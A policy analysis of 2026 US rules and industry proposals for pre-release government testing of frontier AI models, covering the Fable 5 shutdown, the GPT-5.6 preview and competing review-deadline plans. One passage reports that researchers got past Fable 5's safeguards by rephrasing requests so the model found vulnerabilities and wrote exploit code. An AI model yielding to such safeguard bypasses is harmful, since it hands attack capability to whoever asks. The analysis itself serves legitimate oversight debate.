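Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a procedure. The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting senior White House officials and CISA, which protects civilian networks.

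The trigger is therefore a test result, and the test covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone engineer a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Under the 2023 order, Alder could work out whether it had to report from the size of its model and training data. The 2026 threshold is classified, so Alder has to ask whether Heron qualifies. The procedure, which the order calls a voluntary framework, lets Alder ask while Heron is still in development.

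If the NSA designates Heron, Alder can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so access for a week would comply with the order. The period ends when the partners get the model, and the public may get it much later. Many press reports described a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* considers this a misreading.

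Suppose Alder gives the government access to Heron on 1 March and uses the full period. Its partners get the model on 31 March. If they need six weeks to find and repair flaws in their own systems, the public gets Heron on 12 May, 72 days after the government did. The order sets no limit on the partners' phase, and Just Security points out that a developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely. Even a short delay can harm customers. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, notes that if a new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, customers may have to live with the flaw for an extra month.

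The government and the developer choose the partners together. The order gives no criteria for choosing them, but its stated aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Early access for partners is the most useful part of the arrangement if the danger is hacking, because a hospital's software supplier can use Heron to find and fix a flaw before criminals can use Heron to find it. But early access also gives a commercial advantage to a partner such as a bank that gets a new model six weeks before its rivals.

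Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot rely on section 3 to create such a requirement, but this is narrower than a ban on licensing, because a later clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Another clause prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. In any case, as Just Security observes, the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorising one.

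The order has no provision for what happens if officials are still testing Heron, or are worried about it, when the 30 days end. Because participation is voluntary, Alder could release the model anyway. It could even release it on day 10, after an explicit warning from the NSA. The window therefore lacks two parts of a notice-and-wait rule, since developers have no duty to wait and officials' objections have no legal effect. Companies that close a merger during a second request, by contrast, break the law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that a developer that went ahead without the government's approval might still fear legal and financial retaliation.

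More ordinary weaknesses could also limit the order's effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems gives spies a new target.

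### The 90-day draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to the ceremony, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The leaked draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that this period also came before release to partners. The draft already contained the clause about licensing.

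Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared that it would weaken America's lead over China. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes the draft as a sharp change for an administration that had taken office dismissive of AI safety policy. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March, had called the president that morning and reportedly raised the industry's concern that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing system. The Brennan Center, citing press reports, says that Sacks dropped his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days. Some of Trump's supporters wanted stricter rules, and days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

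Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a 90-day window would put participating developers at a disadvantage, because they would release their models later than developers that didn't take part, but thought the cyber threat justified it. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to review the models, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day window would keep about six models under review at once, and a 30-day window about two.

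Two new models still arrive each month under the shorter window, so a fixed staff can spend the same average of half a month's work on each. The shorter window delays developers less, but it makes it harder for testers to cope when several models arrive together, and it rules out any test that takes longer than 30 days.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and long before the framework existed. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong filters against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

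At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off every foreign national from both models, in the United States and abroad, including its own foreign employees. The directive came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that had surveyed AI developers in 2024, and relied on export controls. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

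The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They phrased their requests in a way that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House was worried about China gaining access to Mythos 5.

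Anthropic tested the technique and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as an extra margin of safety.

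Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. In its own account, Anthropic promised to let officials test new models and their safeguards before broad release, have its staff work alongside them and set aside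 some of its computing power for the government's tests.

### Did the risk justify the shutdown?

Officials arguably had good reason to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Officials who learned that somebody had bypassed those safeguards three days after launch could not immediately know how broadly the technique would work. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", which suggests that the government had first asked for voluntary action.

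The evidence made public since then mostly favours Anthropic. Anthropic has a stake in the results of its own tests, but other laboratories can repeat them, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Kimi could do the same work, cutting off foreign users of Fable 5 denied China very little. The government has not published evidence of a more serious threat. Based on what is known, a pause of a day or two to check Amazon's report would have been easier to defend than one of nearly three weeks.

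Some critics wondered whether an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had influenced the decision. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied any connection, according to the Brennan Center.

A 30-day window might not have prevented any of this. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and Amazon's researchers still found something new within days. A waiting period gives a limited number of testers a limited time, and many more people try to break a model once it is released. Officials therefore also need a way to act after release, and in June the only one they found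 was export law.

### Export controls as a means to stop a release

Export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", which means giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. This is why the directive applied to Anthropic's own staff. A company needs a licence from BIS to proceed.

This method can stop a release quickly. BIS sent Anthropic a letter, reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply, and had both models offline the same evening. BIS did not have to publish its reasons or prove its case first, whereas an antitrust agency that wants to block a merger after the waiting period must persuade a federal judge.

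The Atlantic Council considers export controls a poor fit for this use. They normally target defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but BIS suspended all access to Fable 5 by foreign nationals without tying the order to a prohibited use. American users lost access too only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep serving Americans after a similar directive, but officials would then have no way to stop a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands, including those of American criminals.

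The method also would not have worked on a model with downloadable weights, because people in other countries would have kept their copies. The government would have to act before such a model was released.

The Atlantic Council proposes keeping an emergency power to restrict models but limiting its use. The Commerce Department would publish the criteria for restricting a model, and BIS would act only on a written finding from CAISI. For an order suspending public access, the finding would have to show broad, continuing harm. Congress's commerce and intelligence committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

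Under those rules, the Fable 5 order would have needed better evidence but could still have lasted as long as it did. The 30-day expiry would matter more in a longer dispute. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that, under the proposal, companies may tell CAISI less if what they disclose can trigger a ban. It therefore says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

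OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government since about late May, including at White House meetings its chief executive, Sam Altman, held in early June. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, wanted OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and that officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

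OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), which adds that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI told customers in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. But it considered cooperation the quickest route to a wide release.

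OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fell short of the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not put together a complete working one by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

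CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI announced a public launch that night and released the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". This process was fairly quick, but the public can't judge whether the changes made GPT-5.6 safer, because nobody has disclosed them.

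OpenAI roughly followed the sequence in section 3: about a month of government previews, then a phase for trusted partners, then public release. It did so five weeks before the framework was due, at the request of officials who had no power under the order to require it. Axios's source denied that the administration was taking a heavier hand, but the request came while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, so OpenAI had an obvious reason not to refuse.

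### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but did not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with invited companies the next day.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August described parts of the framework, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Several parts of the administration would share the review. Officials reportedly encouraged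 companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

That last preference has a drawback for safety as well as a benefit. Tests on a nearly finished model are more informative, but by then the developer has trained the model, announced it to investors and perhaps promised it to customers. A serious flaw is then harder to fix, and there is more pressure to accept a quick repair. Officials may also see the model only after the developer's staff have been using it for months.

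The exclusion of open models is harder to justify. Anyone can download their weights, and nobody can withdraw them after release, so the case for advance review is at least as strong as it is for closed models. By 5 August the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the framework would keep changing with the technology. National security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, since a published test could show attackers what to look for and help developers train a model to pass, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret too. Chilson made this distinction to The Daily Signal, saying there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

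Secrecy could also undermine a voluntary programme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings might not take part because they knew too little about the programme.

On the day the White House announced that the framework was complete, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration about the June episodes. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they posed nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They asked which laws the administration would use to restrict a model, how it would distinguish a single narrow jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They also asked about changes that officials had requested informally, including under the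 threat of export controls.

The senators supported action against real threats but argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They cited the share price of one Chinese AI company, which had roughly doubled after the Fable 5 shutdown. This is weak evidence of lost customers, since a share price can rise for many reasons. The worry is still plausible, because a business that suddenly loses its main AI model will probably want a second supplier that the US government can't shut off.

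On 9 September, a coalition of advocates urged Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it restricted sharing with foreign governments.

### American testers before British ones

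In September, the White House asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the reason as "because they're American companies". A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave the more practical reason that the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners.

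The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the British institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico. The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give British testers early access.

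The request fits the sequence in section 3, in which the government sees a covered model before any other trusted partner, but it was bad for safety. The British institute, which is far better funded than CAISI, had helped to test Fable 5 before its release. If the institute has to wait up to 30 days, either the public release is delayed or the better-funded team has less time to test. Letting both teams test at once avoids the problem, if both can keep a model secure.

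CAISI's independence has also come into question. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but on 8 November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI's findings decide whether a company can release a product worth billions, reporting informally to the president's staff would make political pressure easier to apply and harder to detect. It would also weaken the Atlantic Council's proposal, which depends on CAISI's written finding as a check on the rest of the government.

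The order does not require anyone to disclose whether the NSA designated a later model, such as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, how long officials had access to it, or what they asked the developer to change. The public learned about the reviews in June because Anthropic's customers lost access to a product and OpenAI openly objected to the delay, so it may not learn about reviews that go smoothly.

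### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics from different political camps say that the administration now runs a licensing system in all but name. Adam Conner makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He argues that the government decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without a law from Congress. After the Anthropic directive, every later request carries an implicit threat.

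*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached a similar conclusion on 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. It complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another critic of regulation, told Semafor that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

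The administration rejects the description. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July the green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official cited section 3(c) and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

That is an accurate account of the order, but the government's main actions did not rest on the order.

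| When (2026) | Action | Basis | Could the company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce cuts off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | No |
| Late June | White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Request | Yes |
| August | Officials present the 30-day framework to companies | Executive Order 14409 | Yes |
| September | White House asks companies to keep new models from British testers | Request | Yes |

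For 18 days, Anthropic needed an actual licence, not just a de facto one, to offer Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to much of the world. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreign nationals, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which quotes the letter. Lutnick also posted that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That statement is hard to reconcile with the White House's denial a week later.

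GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI could have refused the government's request, and no official is known to have threatened it. But the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market, which made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, as a company would under an approval rule. Two models in one month don't show that every frontier release now needs permission, especially as the framework leaves out open models and probably most less advanced ones. However, a company can't easily find out whether its own model needs permission.

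Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that the administration acted without published standards or court supervision. Conner argues that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it did.

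Conner therefore wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement on the night of the shutdown, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

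## Review deadlines proposed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Between 2 June and 14 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for having outsiders test frontier models. Only OpenAI proposed a legal deadline for the testers, and a developer could release its model if they missed it. Anthropic proposed no deadline. Hassabis suggested a voluntary review of up to 30 days, which could later become a test that models must pass.

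### OpenAI's deadline

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on the day President Trump signed the order creating the voluntary 30-day window. OpenAI's plan would make the review compulsory. Before public release, CAISI would evaluate what the most capable models can do, how well their safeguards work and what risk remains. The requirement would start only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. OpenAI did not say who would decide when that was, which models would count as the most capable, or how much a model would have to change before it needed a new evaluation.

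Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to finish its review within a period set by statute, but OpenAI did not say how long that period should be. If CAISI ran out of time, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI finished, it could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

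Suppose Congress sets the period at 30 days and Alder gives CAISI access to Heron on 1 March. On 20 March a tester finds the way around Heron's safeguards described earlier. CAISI can recommend that Alder fix the fault before release. Alder can decline, publish the finding and its reasons for declining, and release Heron once the evaluation is over. Alder has nothing to appeal, because CAISI never makes a binding decision. Having to publish may still change Alder's mind, since few companies would want to launch a product alongside an official warning. But if CAISI is too busy to evaluate Heron, Alder can release it on 31 March with no findings to publish.

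OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed the deadline might have to wait before selling it to the government. This would give large developers a reason to want the evaluation finished, but it would not protect members of the public who used the model before then.

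### Whether a missed deadline should mean permission

The most detailed criticism came from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) argues that the review would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. The deadline would matter most when CAISI was overloaded, which is also when a dangerous model would be most likely to get through unexamined. Khan suggests either funding CAISI according to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

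OpenAI partly anticipated this objection by delaying the duty until CAISI was ready and by asking Congress for permanent funding and faster hiring. Khan doubts CAISI will be ready quickly. A House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current allocation, but CAISI would still have to compete with AI companies for a small number of experts. It would also need classified computing facilities. Computing power is a smaller problem, because testing a model takes much less of it than training one.

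An extension would help with a temporary rush but not a lasting shortage of testing capacity. If two models arrived every month and CAISI could test only one, about half would eventually reach their deadline untested, however long the extension was. A longer period would also delay the models that CAISI did test, unless developers could go ahead as soon as testing finished.

The case for OpenAI's deadline is that a developer should not have to wait indefinitely because a government office is short of staff. EPA's backlog of chemical reviews shows that such delays are a real danger, and a frontier model held back for a year could be obsolete by the time it was released. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, found compulsory evaluation hard to oppose if it had a time limit and did not block a release by itself. Khan also sees value in a system that doesn't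 put a single government censor between a company and its customers.

That is a good reason to set a deadline, but not to leave CAISI powerless when it finishes on time. The antitrust agencies also work to a deadline, and they can still extend a review or go to court. Under OpenAI's plan, a fully staffed CAISI would produce more findings but still have no way to act on them. Khan thinks disclosure and later lawsuits can work for most harms, but not for a catastrophe, which a court can't undo.

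thezvi expected that if a test result were alarming enough, the national security agencies would intervene whether or not the law gave them that role, and the major developers would cooperate. This is roughly what happened with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 later in June. The post also quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wanted a civilian agency to do most of the testing without classifying it. Ball thought the secrecy in Trump's order made testing more likely to turn into compulsory licensing.

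OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, developers would face neither the state rules nor a working federal review. OpenAI says the federal framework should come first, but a statute can be in force for years before the office responsible for it can carry it out.

### Anthropic's comparison with aviation

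Anthropic published its plan on 10 June, two days before the government cut off access to Fable 5. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He proposes regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing by a qualified third party. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

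Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a law covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the company's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and would publish a review.

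Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner design needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers. Under the framework, a developer must publish test results when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the independent evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be due only every six months. The framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a particular release, although Amodei evidently intends testing to happen before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting a federal agency to have the power to block releases from the first day. The framework lists that power as one of several options and suggests that legislators could start with something lighter.

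The regulator could act on four kinds of violation. The first three are failing to complete or publish a required document, choosing an evaluator that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and giving a good evaluator too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a model as deployed poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

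The rule about time is the closest Anthropic comes to a waiting period. If Alder gave its evaluator three days with Heron, the regulator could treat the evaluation as inadequate. The rule avoids setting a number of days that may suit one model and not another. But Alder has no date after which it can be sure it has waited long enough, and the evaluator has no fixed period to plan around.

For a violation, the regulator could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation. It could restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases. So if Alder released Heron on 1 March and the evaluator reported a serious danger in June, the usual remedy might block the release of Alder's next model while people kept using Heron.

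Anthropic also lists limits that legislators could choose to place on the regulator. The regulator might have to sue instead of imposing a remedy itself, with a fast-track procedure for imminent catastrophes. A temporary order could take effect before the court ruled, but would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. Developers could also challenge a remedy through expedited court review.

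Another option would bar the regulator from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would help guard against political favouritism, a danger Amodei also raises, but it could prevent officials from acting on what they knew. Suppose an outside researcher showed officials a way around Heron's safeguards that Alder's evaluator had missed. Unless one of the four violations had occurred, officials would have to wait for Alder or the evaluator to find that the risk was significant. Legislators who chose this option would need to make evaluations easy to reopen.

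The quality of the evaluators would therefore matter greatly. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist and that companies may shop for the most lenient one. It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations instead. Khan, writing about OpenAI's separate plan for private assessors, thinks government evaluation may be the better place to start, because there are only about five frontier developers and so little need to build a private industry first.

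### Hassabis's 30 days

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July, after the government had intervened over both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would provide most of the funding. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), independent experts would hold a majority on the board, with industry, government and open-source developers also represented.

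The body would identify frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. It would then work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test these models for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, whereas the White House's unpublished framework reportedly began with closed ones.

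Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily share a model for review up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported the period as at least 30 days, but his essay makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer that shared its model two days before launch would still be within the limit. The developer could also release the model before the body had finished its review, or after the body had objected.

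Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. That would be an approval rule, and Hassabis does not say whether the 30-day limit would still apply. Without the limit, a company could wait indefinitely for its result. Even if the limit applied, he would still have to decide whether a model passed if no result had arrived by day 30. The essay also doesn't describe an appeal, which is a serious omission because the test could keep a product out of the American market.

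Hassabis also wants the assessments to check for good practice, such as watermarking AI-generated images. Watermarking may be a sensible standard, but its absence would be a weaker reason to block a release than a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Before the assessments became compulsory, the body would need to decide which results can stop a release and which only call for improvement.

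### An alternative from outside the companies

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan without a review period. Government examiners would follow each large developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. They would test models, check whether the company was following its published safety framework, and judge whether the framework met federal minimum standards, which the regulator would raise over time.

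The plan covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Private evaluators could later take over part of the work, but only the government could impose a binding penalty. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

The standards would apply to internal deployment as well as public release, so examiners could look at what Alder did with Heron in February. The reviews that OpenAI and Hassabis propose would take place before public release and would not delay a developer's own use of a model. OpenAI separately proposes periodic outside assessments that cover internal deployment. Anthropic would require developers to report on internal models that were substantially riskier than their public ones.

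Each company would have to set out in its framework, in advance, the conditions under which it would stop developing or releasing a model. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the company would have to wait until they resolved the dispute. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, the developer can go ahead when time runs out. Waiting is safer if the regulator's concern is well founded, but the plan sets no time limit for settling disputes, so a cautious regulator could delay a release for months.

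If a model posed a danger that the standards had not anticipated, senior officials could order the company to immediately stop developing, using or releasing it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a further fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or imminent.

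Under this rule, the Fable 5 order, issued on a Friday, would have expired the following Monday unless the government had gone to court. The controls actually lasted 18 days, and the government never had to show a judge its evidence. The 72-hour limit would have given officials time to check Amazon's report over the weekend, but probably not enough to prepare a strong case if the threat had been complicated.

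The table compares the four proposals.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Being among the most capable models, with no threshold given | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Benchmark scores | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus $100 million spent on training in a year |
| Tester | CAISI | Independent evaluators | Industry-funded standards body | Government examiners |
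| Length of review | Set by statute, with no figure given | Not fixed | Up to 30 days at first | Continuous |
| Default on silence | The developer may release | Not specified | The developer may release at first; not specified for the compulsory stage | Not specified for releases; emergency orders lapse |
| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, including a lawsuit | None at first; later, a model that fails can't enter the US market | Federal standards and emergency orders |
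| Appeal | No binding decision to appeal | Expedited court review | Not specified | Court review of emergency orders |

### Small rivals

Large companies may support strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's plan would bring new accusations that the company was trying to lock in its dominance.

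The companies answer that their rules would not affect small developers. OpenAI would review only the most capable systems, and Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. These limits would protect a small company only while its models remain less capable than its larger rivals' models. Khan compares the review to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to join the leading group. How much the review would hurt start-ups depends on where the threshold is and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI has specified neither.

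Suppose a start-up called Birch trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It spends $150 million on training and $300 million on AI research and development in total, and earns $50 million a year. The Americans for Responsible Innovation plan would cover Birch, because Birch passes both of its thresholds. Anthropic's proposal would not, because Birch earns and spends too little. Hassabis's proposal would cover the model if it scored well enough, regardless of Birch's size, and OpenAI's probably would too if the model was among the most capable.

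In this case, Anthropic's plan is easier on a small rival than the plan from outside the industry. That counts against the accusation that Anthropic designed its thresholds to burden competitors. However, Birch's exempt model could be as dangerous as one from Google. Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense as training becomes cheaper.

A compulsory wait would also cost Birch more than Google, even if the government paid for all the testing. Google has other products to sell during a 30-day review, while Birch may have to pay a month of salaries with nothing else to sell. A fixed deadline would especially help Birch, which could then raise enough money in advance to survive the delay.

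The more serious risk is that the leading companies will shape the tests. Hassabis wants the standards body to consult frontier developers on its first evaluations, then build enough expertise to write its own. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Some company involvement is unavoidable because few people elsewhere have the necessary knowledge. But a company that helps write a test can favour methods it already uses, and a newcomer may then have to rebuild its safeguards to pass. Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. These precautions would help small rivals more than a general promise of narrow scope.

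### Changes of position

OpenAI has since called for stronger rules. Axios reported that by mid-July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was advocating a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

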